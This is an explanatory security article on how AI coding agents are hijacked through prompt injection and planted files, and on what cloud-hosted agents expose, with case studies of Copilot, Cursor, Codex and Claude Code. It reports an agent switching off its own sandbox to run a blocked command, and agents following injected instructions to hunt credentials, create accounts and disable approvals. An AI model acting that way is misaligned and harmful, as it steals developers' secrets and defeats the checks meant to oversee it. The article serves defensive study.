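An agent that reads the web can pick up malicious instructions without the developer pasting anything. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Adversa AI asked GitHub's Copilot CLI to read a single web page. The agent was in autopilot mode, so it did not stop to ask for approval. The researchers had encoded the page's malicious commands to get them past safety filters, and had put everything needed for decoding on the same page. Copilot decoded the commands and carried them out. 28 seconds later, the researchers' server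 received the contents of a `.env.prod` file, where many projects keep the passwords for their live systems. Nothing on the screen showed that the file had been sent.

One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused it. When Copilot selects the model automatically, the user doesn't see which one is running, so the same developer could be safe in one session and exposed in the next. GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability, reasoning that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

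GitHub's position is partly reasonable, because the user had also chosen autopilot. But reading web pages is part of a coding agent's ordinary work, and no user could have spotted instructions that were unreadable until the agent decoded them. GitHub had responded similarly to an earlier report, PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*, which showed that Copilot could be made to download and run malware with no approval beyond the developer's initial request. GitHub confirmed the finding but called it a known issue without significant security risk. Turning on Copilot's sandbox might not have protected the `.env.prod` file, since by default sandboxed commands can read the repository and reach the internet.

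Liu and colleagues studied what a coding agent does on a computer when it follows an attacker's instructions. They wrote 314 attack instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They put each one in a file of coding rules, which Cursor and GitHub Copilot load along with a project, and gave one of these assistants a normal task in one of five real codebases. They counted the commands the assistant ran, not what it wrote. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the test, and the rates were similar across programming languages.

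Those figures come from 2025 versions of the tools, running models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and should not be read as today's rates. The assistants' actions are more durable evidence, and included searching the disk for cloud credentials and SSH keys, creating user accounts and changing the system's login configuration. When one instruction asked for local cloud credentials, the assistant began by searching the whole disk, found that too slow, and narrowed the search to the home directory. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know how a particular laptop is organised, because the agent works it out. Switching off the assistant's terminal did not fully solve the problem, since the assistant could still write harmful calls into source code that the developer would later run.

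These attacks usually steal much less on a throwaway remote machine. It doesn't have the developer's home directory, where the AWS login file is stored, and a fresh copy of the repository normally lacks `.env` files because developers tell Git to ignore them. But the agent would still follow the attacker's instructions, so if a team loads live passwords into the machine to run its tests, the attack can steal those.

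### Instructions and hooks that stay on the laptop

A laptop keeps its files between sessions, including forgotten ones. In October 2026, Forever Security reported that a customer's coding agent had tried to install `function-color`, a malicious npm package. The instruction came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder, where the session had started. Codex, Cursor and other agents read project instructions from files with this name. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code has also done so since September 2026 when it finds no file in its own format.

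The planted AGENTS.md file was 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it presented the installation of an npm package as tool setup before the user's task. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, blocked the installation with its software before any code ran, and npm no longer carries the package. In Forever's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026). About half of Forever's customers start agents in the Downloads folder, and Claude Code alone had opened more than 1,300 sessions there. Nobody outside Forever has checked these numbers.

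How the file got onto the customer's machine remains unknown. Marc David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) reports that Forever Security could not determine how it arrived, and KIberblick and VPNLab.io agree. The summary at the top of Forever's *Markdown Is the New Executable* suggests that a website planted it, because it explains that a website can quietly put such a file on a visitor's computer and then says the company caught this on a customer's machine. Forever did show that a web page can save a file with a name and contents of the attacker's choosing, without a click, so the file could have come from a website.

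The attack works because outsiders can leave files in Downloads and people start agents there. A throwaway machine has no such folder. An agent running on one would still load an `AGENTS.md` committed to the repository, but an attacker would first have to get that file past code review.

Ordinary malware can use a coding agent's hooks to run again after the initial infection. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that had infected more than 400 npm packages. Heaton recounts that it steals cloud keys and deployment secrets from developers' machines. It also plants hooks that run it again whenever a developer opens a project or starts a session with a coding agent. The harness runs these hooks like any others, without involving the model. The worm uses the agent's configuration as older malware used a computer's list of startup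 programs. In June 2026, SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) had described a worm that targeted coding agents through GitHub repositories, which may or may not be related.

An agent can also weaken its own settings. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in GitHub Copilot, since recorded as a vulnerability, in which instructions hidden in source files led the assistant to change the editor's settings so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. On a laptop, such a change stays in force until someone notices it. Many sandbox escapes also depend on changes that persist. In almost every case that Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel reproduced in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (2026), the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load.

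Deleting a throwaway machine also deletes any hooks and altered settings on its disk. Anything the agent or the worm has written to the repository survives, because a merged settings file reaches every colleague who fetches the code and every later remote session.

### Browsers built into the tools

Several coding tools now contain a small browser so that the developer and the agent can preview a web project. An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile, so it does not let a page run commands on the computer or fake the address in the address bar, and it does not let a local file read the user's other files. Forever Security tested whether the built-in browsers keep these rules, and Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, reports that all five products broke one of them. A page could get Cursor to run an attacker's command, and Copilot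 could display a false address. In VS Code, Claude Desktop and Codex, opening one local page could expose every other file on the computer.

The file-reading attack starts with a project that looks like an ordinary financial report. The developer asks the assistant to set it up according to its README, the assistant offers a link to a page in the project, and the developer clicks it. Codex did not limit which files the page could open. VS Code and Claude Desktop limit such a page to its project folder, but they did not apply the limit to web workers, which are background scripts that a page can start, so a worker could open any file.

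To find its targets, the page mapped the disk one folder at a time by reading the hidden index files that macOS writes into each folder the user has opened in Finder. On the researchers' machine, it collected SSH keys, `.env` files and npm tokens and sent them out. The model only offered the link, and the attack used no agent commands, so a sandbox around those commands would not have stopped it.

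Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever's reports and pointed to the trust prompt, which the developer had accepted. Their argument has some force, because a malicious project that the developer has trusted can already run hooks with the user's full access, so a page that reads files gives the attacker nothing new. But both companies had limited which files a page may read, and that limit would be pointless if trusting a project meant trusting it with the whole disk. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, argues that nobody can use an agent in a folder without trusting the folder, so everybody clicks "Trust". Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's. OpenAI had not answered Forever. On 29 October, Codex and VS Code still had no fix.

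An attacker could exploit Cursor's flaw with only a web page and one press of Enter by the developer. The page had a harmless "Start setup" button with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent read the hidden text and asked to run the command, and the developer approved it. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. This time the command ran and opened the calculator. The incident supports the earlier point about approvals, since a developer who expected a setup step had little reason to refuse one. Cursor and GitHub have released fixes.

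Like browsers, local servers can take input from outside. Developers often run small servers meant only for other programs on the same machine, and tend to leave them unprotected because they seem private. Anthropic says toolmakers should treat these servers like the open internet. Liu and colleagues list two related flaws in older versions of Cursor. Before version 2.0, a visit to a website with hidden instructions could lead the agent to run commands without approval. In version 1.7 and earlier, an attacker could impersonate an untrusted MCP server during login and inject commands.

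Cloud agents can also use browsers, and a hostile page can mislead them just as well. An attacker who used such a page to escape the browser would find a copy of the repository and some system files, but not the developer's other projects, the SSH keys in their home directory, or Finder indexes for locating them.

### Replies from a colleague's service

The attacks so far begin with something an outsider has planted. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a source that developers have better reason to trust, a colleague's running program. Suppose one developer maintains a company's server software and another builds the web pages that use it. The second developer's agent calls the server, gets an error and reads the explanation to fix the problem. An attacker who controls the server can put a false remedy in that explanation, such as changing the permissions on a file on the second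 developer's machine. The server is a legitimate source of information about its own state, but it has no authority over that developer's files. The attack works because the agent does have that authority and follows the advice.

The researchers built a small application in four programming languages and tried ten attacks on it with five models. Some attacks wasted resources, some exposed information and others altered the state of the project. Of 3,000 trials, 2,845 (94.8%) succeeded. The attacks succeeded less often against commercial agents, at 61.3% for Codex and 58.7% for Claude Code. Both products suppressed several attacks that explicitly named a sensitive command or path, but several of these worked again when the researchers rephrased the request as a general diagnosis.

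Another experiment helps explain the high rates. The researchers kept the task and the malicious text identical, down to the byte, and changed only the place where the agent met it:

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In a debugging file in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| In a log from the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| In the error reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

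A model that nearly always ignores instructions in a suspicious file can nearly always obey the same words in an error message. The test covered only three actions in a purpose-built setting and used models that the leading companies have since surpassed, so the gap between the rows matters more than the exact percentages. Tests that plant text in files may therefore understate what a hostile service can do.

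A live service can also continue an attack by repeating its instructions with each reply and adapting them to what the agent has done so far. In one attack, the service led agents to debug repeatedly, using more than 2,000 times as much text as the task normally needs, and the victim pays for that text. In another, the agent copied the malicious instructions into a file that then influenced a new agent.

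Fu and colleagues found that general warnings in the agent's instructions hardly helped. Explicit rules about forbidden operations cut the success rate sharply, but they also made agents refuse legitimate work. Agents cannot ignore error messages, because they need them to fix bugs. The researchers suggest tying each reply to what its sender has authority over and checking sensitive actions when the agent attempts them, but they did not build such a system.

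This attack depends less on the laptop than any of the others do. The laptop holds files and logins worth attacking, and the developer's VPN connection usually reaches the internal services where colleagues run unfinished software. But the attack crosses a boundary between people's responsibilities, which Fu and colleagues note need not coincide with a machine or a network. An agent on a throwaway machine with no route to the internal network would never receive the colleague's reply, though it would still receive test failures and deployment errors from systems that other people control. An agent trapped in a debugging loop also runs up the same bill wherever its commands run.

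## What does a cloud-hosted agent hold, and what limits it?

A cloud-hosted agent starts without the developer's home directory, but it still needs the code, a way to send changes back, and sometimes keys for the services the code uses. What an attacker gains by hijacking it depends on how the vendor supplies these and on which outside addresses the machine can contact.

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in a web browser and asks it to fix a failing test in one repository. The agent can access different credentials at each stage of the session.

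### Before the agent starts

Anthropic creates a virtual machine for the session, running Ubuntu Linux with common programming languages, databases and build tools. The developer can't log in to this machine and has to ask Claude even to list files. As Anthropic described the service in July 2026, the developer's personal settings, tool servers and cloud logins stay on the laptop. Single sign-on for Amazon's cloud doesn't work inside the session either, because it needs a browser.

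The machine then clones the repository from GitHub. Every command in the session can read whatever the team has committed, including passwords committed by mistake. Claude Code also runs the project's hooks, as it would on a laptop.

If a developer starts a cloud session from a terminal, in a repository that has no remote copy or lacks Anthropic's GitHub app, Claude Code uploads the repository from the developer's machine. According to Anthropic, the upload normally includes the history of every branch and any uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest credentials, such as `.env` or `id_rsa`. On Windows without WSL, it uploads changes to tracked files regardless of their names. Claude Code could therefore upload a live password that a developer has temporarily put in a tracked settings file, even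 on macOS or Linux if the file's name doesn't suggest credentials.

If the environment has a setup script, it runs next, before Claude Code launches. Teams use these scripts to install packages and tools. The script runs as root, the account with full control of the machine, and anyone who uses the environment can read it. If a team pastes a registry token into the script to download a private package, everyone who shares the environment can see the token.

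When the script finishes, Anthropic saves a snapshot of the disk. Later sessions in the same environment start from the snapshot and skip the script. Anthropic rebuilds the snapshot after about seven days, or when someone changes the script or the allowed network hosts. The snapshot keeps files but not running programs, so any password the script wrote to disk and any malicious package it installed are present in every session that starts from the snapshot. Anthropic takes the snapshot before Claude Code starts, so it doesn't include the agent's own changes, and a hijacked agent can't use it to reach the next session.

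### How the credential proxy works

The session needs access to a GitHub account to clone a private repository and push changes to it. Anthropic provides this access through a credential proxy, a service outside the agent's machine that attaches the real credential to requests, so the agent never holds it. Copying the developer's GitHub token onto the machine would be simpler, but any command run there could read it.

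Anthropic keeps the developer's GitHub credential encrypted on its servers and gives the session's machine a short-lived credential specific to that session. When the agent runs `git push`, Git sends the request to a proxy with the temporary credential. The proxy verifies the credential and rejects certain operations. It forwards other requests to GitHub with the developer's real credential, and GitHub applies the permissions of the account the developer connected.

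Programs that use GitHub's other functions, such as opening a pull request, work in a similar way. Many of them look for a token in the environment variable `GH_TOKEN`. In a cloud session this variable normally contains only the placeholder `proxy-injected`, and the proxy adds the real credential to each outgoing request. Requests to GitHub's API can reach only the repositories attached to the session, even if the developer's account has access to hundreds.

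An agent that searches the whole machine on an attacker's behalf therefore finds no long-lived GitHub credential. It can still make malicious pushes during the session, because they carry the same temporary credential as legitimate ones. This protection is similar to ssh-agent's on a laptop, but the proxy also checks each request's operation and repository.

The machine always needs its own credential so that the proxy can recognise the session. OpenAI recommends the same arrangement, which it calls a credential broker, to companies that build agents with its Agents API. It warns that code written by the agent can still read the key that connects the machine to OpenAI's service. OpenAI limits the damage by making that key work only for that connection.

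Developers can also undo the protection by putting a personal GitHub token in the environment's settings. Claude Code passes it to the machine unchanged, so every command can read the real token, and so can everyone else who uses that environment.

### What the network levels leave open

The vendor's egress control matters as much as the credentials. In July 2026, a Claude Code environment had one of four network levels:

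| Level | What the session can contact through its own network |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Trusted (the default) | An approved list of package registries, code hosts, cloud services and similar sites |
| Custom | The customer's own list, with or without the default one |
| Full | Any domain |

By December 2026, Anthropic called the default level "Limited". Web traffic passes through a proxy, separate from the one for GitHub, that filters requests and logs the host names each session requested. Investigators could use that log after an incident.

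The approved list is broad. In July it had more than 150 entries, including every address under `amazonaws.com` and Google's storage service. The default level would block a connection to a server at an attacker's own domain, but not an upload to the attacker's own Amazon storage account. A team that needs only one package registry can close most of this gap with a custom list.

Even the strictest network access level leaves three channels open. GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy that works at every level. Connectors, the tool servers that a user attaches to a session through a Claude account, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers. An agent with no network access could therefore copy source code into an issue tracker through a connector, although some connector calls wait for the developer's approval. Claude Code must also contact Anthropic's service to reach the model,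 and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave the machine that way.

Cursor's cloud agents start with fewer limits. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, they have internet access by default, though customers can restrict which domains they can reach, and they run all terminal commands without asking. Cursor runs commands automatically so that the agent can repeat its tests without waiting for a person. Working unattended is also the main attraction of a cloud session, but security then depends more on the network rules because nobody reviews a command before it runs.

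### From readable variables to network secrets

Many projects need keys besides the one for GitHub. For example, a web shop's tests might call a payment company's trial service. On a laptop, the key for that service would be in a `.env` file. The clone in the cloud normally lacks that file, so the tests fail there.

In July 2026, the only built-in way to supply such a key was an environment variable in the environment's settings. Each session copied these variables at startup, and any command could read them, as could anyone who used the environment. If administrators shared an environment with the whole organisation, every member's sessions received its values. Anthropic said that it had no dedicated store for secrets and told users not to add API keys or other credentials. Developers whose tests needed a key could either skip those tests or add the key despite the warning.

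By November, Anthropic had added network secrets. The user stores a key with the cloud environment, and Anthropic attaches it to matching requests after they leave the session's machine. This extends the GitHub proxy's approach to other services. Claude Code's local sandbox has a comparable option, `mask`, but its proxy runs on the developer's laptop, where the real key also has to be. In the cloud, the key and the software that attaches it are both outside the machine the agent controls.

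Replacing a readable variable with a network secret matters most after the session ends. If the payment key is in a readable variable, a hijacked agent could print it and send it to an allowed host, and the attacker could use it from anywhere until someone replaced it. With a network secret, the agent has no key to print, but it can still make requests that the payment service will accept. If the key allows refunds, the agent can issue them. Teams should therefore still create keys with few permissions, even when the agent never sees them.

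The method works only for secrets that travel in a network request. A program that signs a file with a key, for example, needs the key in its own memory. Environment variables are still available for ordinary settings, and a credential that someone puts in one is as exposed as it was in July.

### Pushing the branch and ending the session

When the test passes, the agent pushes its work to a branch. Anthropic has relaxed the limits on this step. In July 2026, the GitHub proxy accepted pushes only to the session's current working branch. By November, it rejected only branch deletions and pushes of tags (labels that often mark releases) or anything else that isn't a branch.

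GitHub now determines which branches the session can update by applying the repository's protection rules to the access that the developer connected. If that access can bypass a rule, the rule doesn't stop the agent, so a senior developer who can push directly to the main branch may pass that permission on to every session they start. A team that relied on the proxy to keep agents off its main branch now has to set protection rules for that branch, and it should check who is exempt from them.

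After the push, the developer can turn on a feature called auto-fix, which has Claude watch the pull request, investigate failed tests and reviewers' comments, and push further changes. Claude's replies appear under the developer's GitHub username, labelled as Claude Code's. Some repositories run automation when someone comments on a pull request, and that automation may change live servers. Anthropic warns that Claude's replies can trigger it. A session with auto-fix can therefore push code and comment under the developer's name, and its comments may lead to changes on live servers even though it holds no credential for them.

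Anthropic reclaims the virtual machine once the session has been idle for a while. If the developer reopens the session, Anthropic restores the conversation on a new machine but not the commands that were still running. The conversation remains on Anthropic's servers until the developer deletes the session, and it can include any file or secret that a command printed.

### GitHub's Copilot cloud agent

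Copilot's cloud agent takes tasks from GitHub issues, pull request comments or chat, and works on a temporary machine in GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated build jobs. According to GitHub's *Application card*, GitHub destroys this machine after each session, so nothing on its disk carries over to the next session.

When GitHub launched the agent in May 2025, the agent could push only to branches it had created, and workflows did not run on its pull requests until a person approved them. A workflow is an automated job, such as a test run, that GitHub starts when new code arrives. Workflows often hold secrets that the agent lacks, such as a password for publishing software. Without the approval step, a hijacked agent could alter a test script, push it, and have the build machine run it with those secrets. The developer who had assigned the task also could not approve the resulting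 pull request.

Claude Code's auto-fix feature depends on tests running after each push. If those tests have access to secrets, so does the code the agent has just written.

Copilot's agent does not automatically receive the repository's build secrets, but an administrator can add secrets specifically for it, which its commands can then read as environment variables. GitHub also scans the agent's new code for vulnerabilities, exposed secrets and unsafe dependencies, and the agent tries to fix what the scans find. The scans help against careless code and known bad packages, but a deliberate backdoor that resembles ordinary program logic would be harder to catch.

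A firewall limits the agent's internet access by default. GitHub always allows the hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub. It also enables a recommended list of package repositories, container registries, certificate authorities and sites that supply test browsers. Administrators can allow a whole domain or only one path on a site, so a company can let the agent download from one project's folder on a shared server without opening the other folders.

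When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request or to a comment, showing the address and the command that made the request. If a routine bug fix involved a request to an unfamiliar server, the reviewer has good reason to look closer.

GitHub acknowledges that the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It does not cover tool servers, so a tool that can fetch web pages may contact addresses that the agent's own commands cannot. It also does not cover the setup steps that a team configures to prepare the machine. Those steps typically install packages, and a malicious package can run code during installation, when the firewall would not stop it from sending out any secrets it found. GitHub adds that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall, and advises customers not to treat it as a comprehensive security solution.

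### OpenAI's Codex cloud

OpenAI initially protected secrets in Codex cloud by removing them before the agent started. *Codex Cloud Environments* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an environment tied to one GitHub repository, with a setup script, variables, secrets and a network policy. In the version that OpenAI documented in March 2026, secrets existed only while the setup script ran. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts had full internet access, but the agent had none unless the customer turned it on. Willison's *Codex agent internet access* covers the launch of that option, which OpenAI introduced with a warning about prompt injection and stolen code.

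This arrangement is stricter than a credential proxy in one respect. Because the secret had been removed, a hijacked agent could neither read nor use it. But the agent also couldn't run a test that needed the key, which limited the tasks it could finish. The setup script had both the secrets and open network access, so a malicious package that ran during installation could steal them before the model did anything. A script could also leave a secret exposed to the agent by writing it to a file that remained on the disk.

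Codex Cloud customers who turned on internet access could restrict it to a list called "Common Dependencies". PromptArmor's *configuring codex securely across every platform and use case* found that data could still get out with this restriction in place. It also noted that Codex Cloud, unlike the desktop app, could read only the code files it received at the start.

OpenAI has since rebuilt the product around reusable environments, as *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026) announced on OpenAI's developer forum on 30 September. The new rules on secrets resemble Anthropic's. According to *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (CodeReport Global, 2026), a second-hand guide to OpenAI's documentation, a program can read an ordinary environment variable directly. For a network secret, it receives a placeholder, and a proxy substitutes the real value on requests to allowed destinations. The substitution works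 only for HTTPS on its standard port, so a database password sent over another protocol would need a different solution.

In the new version, network access is set for each environment. The choices include a preset for package managers and a list of custom domains, and the guide recommends starting with one of these. A company's workspace settings can restrict access further. An environment can also join a private network through the VPN company Tailscale, whose default rules would let the agent reach nearly everything on that network.

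The new Codex also prepares its environments differently from Claude Code. The developer selects the repositories, and Codex inspects the project, installs what it needs and tests the result. Once the developer publishes the environment, each new task starts from its prepared disk. If malicious text in the repository misled Codex during preparation, every later task could start from a compromised machine. The developer has a chance to catch this before publishing, when Codex presents a setup report and the prepared files for review.

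Individual tasks also keep their state. When a developer reopens a task, it still has its uncommitted changes and installed tools, even if the team has since published a corrected environment. A team that finds a malicious package in an environment would therefore have to deal with the tasks already started from it as well as the environment itself. Keeping state makes long tasks more convenient, but it gives an attacker a better chance of persistence than a machine that the vendor wipes after each session.

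### What each agent holds

The Codex entries describe the version from autumn 2026 unless they mention the earlier one.

| | Claude Code cloud session | Copilot cloud agent | Codex cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code on the machine | Clone from GitHub, or an upload from the laptop | Repository for the assigned task | Repositories selected for the environment |
| How changes reach GitHub | Temporary credential, with the real one attached by a proxy | Pushes to its own branches, under the launch rules | Developer reviews the changes before a commit or pull request |
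| Other secrets | Readable variables, and network secrets kept outside the machine | Readable secrets that an administrator adds for the agent | Readable variables, and network secrets replaced by placeholders |
| Internet access | Approved domains by default | Approved domains by default | Set for each environment; off by default for the agent in the earlier version |
| Outside the main network limits | GitHub proxy, connectors and Anthropic's own service | Tool servers and setup steps | Setup scripts in the earlier version |
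| What remains afterwards | Snapshot from setup, and the conversation | Nothing on the machine's disk | Prepared environment and each task's files |

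## Which attacks work against a cloud-hosted agent?

A throwaway remote machine lacks most of what an attacker looks for on a laptop, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the agent still reads issues, web pages, error messages and other people's code. An attacker who hijacks the agent gets what the agent needs for its job: the code, permission to propose changes, and a GitHub credential.

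An attacker may want the code itself. An agent has to read a private repository to fix the code in it, and default network rules often let data out, for example to the cloud storage services on Claude Code's approved list, where anyone can rent space. If source code is a company's most valuable secret, a leak from the vendor's machine does as much harm as a leak from a laptop.

A hijacked agent can also write harmful code and propose it. Microsoft's threat researchers found an attempt at this in a fork, an independent copy, of a large open-source documentation project. An AI bot there handled new issues and could search and read files and open pull requests. Someone opened an issue that looked like a request for diagnostic telemetry and listed exact steps, which the bot followed, proposing a page that contained an invisible image. If a maintainer had merged the change, the image would have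 run a script in each reader's browser and sent the reader's session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test the method. The attacker had no write access to the repository and relied on the bot's. Wiping the bot's machine would not have helped, because the harmful line was already in the pull request.

The agent can also misuse its credential, even when a credential proxy keeps the real token off the machine. The harm it can do depends on what the token permits, which varies a good deal across the known attacks.

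### Authority that comes with the machine

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, argues that many of the risks of cloud agents come from excess privilege and not from new kinds of software bug. He treats an agent as a combination of a model, a set of tools, an environment in which the tools run, and the authority available there. Trouble starts when that authority exceeds what the task needs, because every tool the agent uses inherits it. Goel sorts the risks into six categories:

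| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-intent mismatch | The agent's tools can do more than the task needs | An agent that should only review code uses its shell to change files |
| Ambient authority leakage | Commands inherit the machine's credentials and network access | An agent uses a container's Amazon login while working on untrusted code |
| Indirect secret exposure | Secrets come out through logs or error messages | A failed build prints an access key in its log |
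| State persistence and propagation | A change outlasts the session | An altered configuration file affects later deployments |
| Prompt injection | Text the agent reads overrides its instructions | A comment in the code tells the agent to delete files |
| Composition and chaining | Steps that are harmless alone do harm together | Whoever controls an input file can make the agent overwrite other files |

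The categories overlap, as Goel acknowledges. Prompt injection is mostly a way in, while ambient authority determines what the attacker finds afterwards.

Goel also describes three typical deployments. The first is a coding agent with a shell in a container that also holds credentials. The second is a company-wide assistant with its own broad login, which employees can use to obtain code they don't have permission to read. The third is an agent that can start build jobs. Even if the agent runs in a strict sandbox, those jobs may have production passwords and permission to deploy. The agent can write a script, have a build job run it, and read the job's log. He calls this privilege amplification, and a company that examines only the agent's own machine would miss it.

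Goel tested four of these risks with a small agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It could read files, write files, run shell commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. He ran each scenario ten times without a defence and ten times with one, which makes 80 runs in total:

| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the shell where file tools would do | Fewer tools | 40%, 0% | 70%, 60% |
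| Agent follows instructions planted in the repository | Filter on the text | 90%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Agent reads secrets from environment variables | Remove the secrets | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Pipeline script sends out secrets | Policy check on the pipeline | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

The three defences that limited what the agent could do worked in every run. The filter, which had to separate malicious text from legitimate text, let half the attacks through. It also added about 54 minutes to the measured running time, because the agent kept retrying around the filtered content. The scenarios are synthetic and use a single model, and Goel offers them as an illustration. With only ten runs each, zero failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. The pattern is plausible, though, because an agent can't leak a secret that isn't in its environment.

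### A branch name that ran as a command

In December 2025, Phantom Labs, the research team at the security company BeyondTrust, told OpenAI about a flaw in Codex that could be exploited without prompt injection. When a developer started a cloud task, Codex created a container, cloned the chosen branch of the repository and logged in to GitHub with the developer's access token. According to The Hacker News (2026), Codex did not properly sanitize the branch name before using it in the container.

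Codex placed the branch name inside a shell command that prepared the container, so a name containing characters that the shell treats as instructions could run commands. GitHub does not allow ordinary spaces in branch names, but Daniel Vaughan's *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (2026) explains that the shell can turn other characters into the spaces a command needs. The researchers also used a Unicode character that looks like a space so that the command would not stand out in the interface.

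The planted command ran while Codex was still setting up the container, so neither a more robust model nor a person approving the agent's commands would have stopped it. The command could read the GitHub token and leak it through the task's output or a network request, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026).

To use the flaw against other people, an attacker needed permission to create a branch in a repository they shared. The attacker could then steal a token from any developer who started a Codex task on that branch. The researchers also found a version that did not require a colleague to start a task. When they mentioned `@codex` in a pull request comment, Codex started a code review in a new container, and the planted command ran there too. This exposed a different credential, the token GitHub issues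 to an installed app.

The number of victims depended on the repository. BeyondTrust automated the attack against several users of one repository, but nobody has published a count of the people exposed. SecurityWeek points out in *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* that an open-source project might have had victims at several companies. But such projects usually let only trusted maintainers create branches, so an attacker would first have had to become a maintainer or take over a maintainer's account.

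The researchers also showed that someone who copied the login Codex stores on a developer's computer could exploit the flaw by sending the malicious request directly to OpenAI's servers. The attacker could then obtain a GitHub token that had never been on that computer.

OpenAI released a first fix on 23 December, a week after the report. On 30 January 2026 it added stricter input checks and safer handling of shell commands, and reduced the scope and lifetime of the tokens. It rated the flaw critical and confirmed the full repair on 5 February. BeyondTrust published its findings on 30 March. Vaughan reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

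A narrower token would have removed most of the attacker's gain. The token was already short-lived, but SecurityWeek notes that an automated attack could steal and use it before it expired. Its scope mattered more than its lifetime, because the serious loss was access to the victim's other repositories. An attacker who can create a branch in a repository already has write access there, so a token limited to that repository would have added little except the ability to act under a colleague's name, with any extra rights the colleague had there. A credential proxy would have gone further by keeping the real token out of the container, so the command could not read it.

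### An issue that changed after the maintainer read it

GitHub released Copilot's cloud agent for public testing on 19 May 2025. Two days later, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) reported a way to use the agent to steal a repository's secrets. As *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes, the attacker needed only a GitHub account and an idea for a feature that a maintainer would want to assign to Copilot.

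GitHub required a person to approve any workflow run that Copilot triggered. But Copilot could also write workflow files, and the rule did not cover runs that someone else triggered from a workflow Copilot had written.

The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker opened an issue with a harmless request. Khan's example asked for a file describing humane development practices.
2. A maintainer read the issue, saw nothing wrong and assigned it to Copilot.
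3. Within seconds, before Copilot read the issue, the attacker edited it. Khan put extra instructions inside a web address in the text, asking for a workflow that would check incoming pull requests and pass a secret to a tool the attacker controlled.
4. Copilot wrote the feature and the workflow and pushed both to its branch.
5. The attacker restored the original issue and deleted the record of the edit.
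6. The attacker opened a pull request against Copilot's branch. At the time, the chosen trigger ran the workflow from that branch with access to secrets, and GitHub did not ask anyone to approve the run.

The attacker's tool then had every secret available to the repository and a GitHub token with full write access. Most maintainers would probably have missed instructions in a long web address anyway, but because of the edit, even a maintainer who inspected the raw text of the issue would have approved something different from what Copilot received.

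GitHub blocked this trigger on Copilot's branches within two days and closed the gap between review and reading in July 2025. In December it restricted the trigger to workflow files from the repository's default branch, which removed the route more generally. François Proulx of Boost Security independently found the first attack a few days after Khan. Khan had also reported a second attack but withheld the details because it still worked on 2 December.

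Limiting Copilot's token to one repository would not have helped here, because Copilot's own access was already narrow and the secrets went to the workflow it wrote. Removing its permission to change workflow files, which GitHub treats as a separate permission, would have stopped the attack. GitHub also had a safer model in Dependabot, its automatic package updater. Jobs started by Dependabot's pull requests get a read-only GitHub token and a separate set of secrets. With those limits, Copilot's planted workflow would have had access to little worth stealing.

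### Build jobs that take instructions from strangers

Khan's attack needed a maintainer to assign the issue. Many teams have removed that step by running an agent in a build job that starts whenever someone opens an issue or comments on a pull request. On a public repository, a stranger can then start an agent session and supply its input at an hour when no developer is there to interrupt it.

A build machine is disposable, as in other cloud sessions, but its contents can be far more valuable than those of a vendor's coding session. According to Microsoft, it may hold cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services, in addition to the code and a GitHub token. Build jobs need such credentials to release and deploy software, but a developer's laptop may not have them.

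In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack on these agents that he called "Comment and Control". The attacker writes instructions where the agent will read them on GitHub. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent, and Guan obtained keys or tokens in each case.

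Microsoft reported a related flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Action that same month. For build jobs that outsiders could start, Anthropic ran the shell inside a sandbox and removed secrets from the shell's environment variables. As on a laptop, the file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox, in Claude Code's main process. Linux exposes that process's environment variables as a file, so a hijacked agent could use the tool to read the job's Anthropic key.

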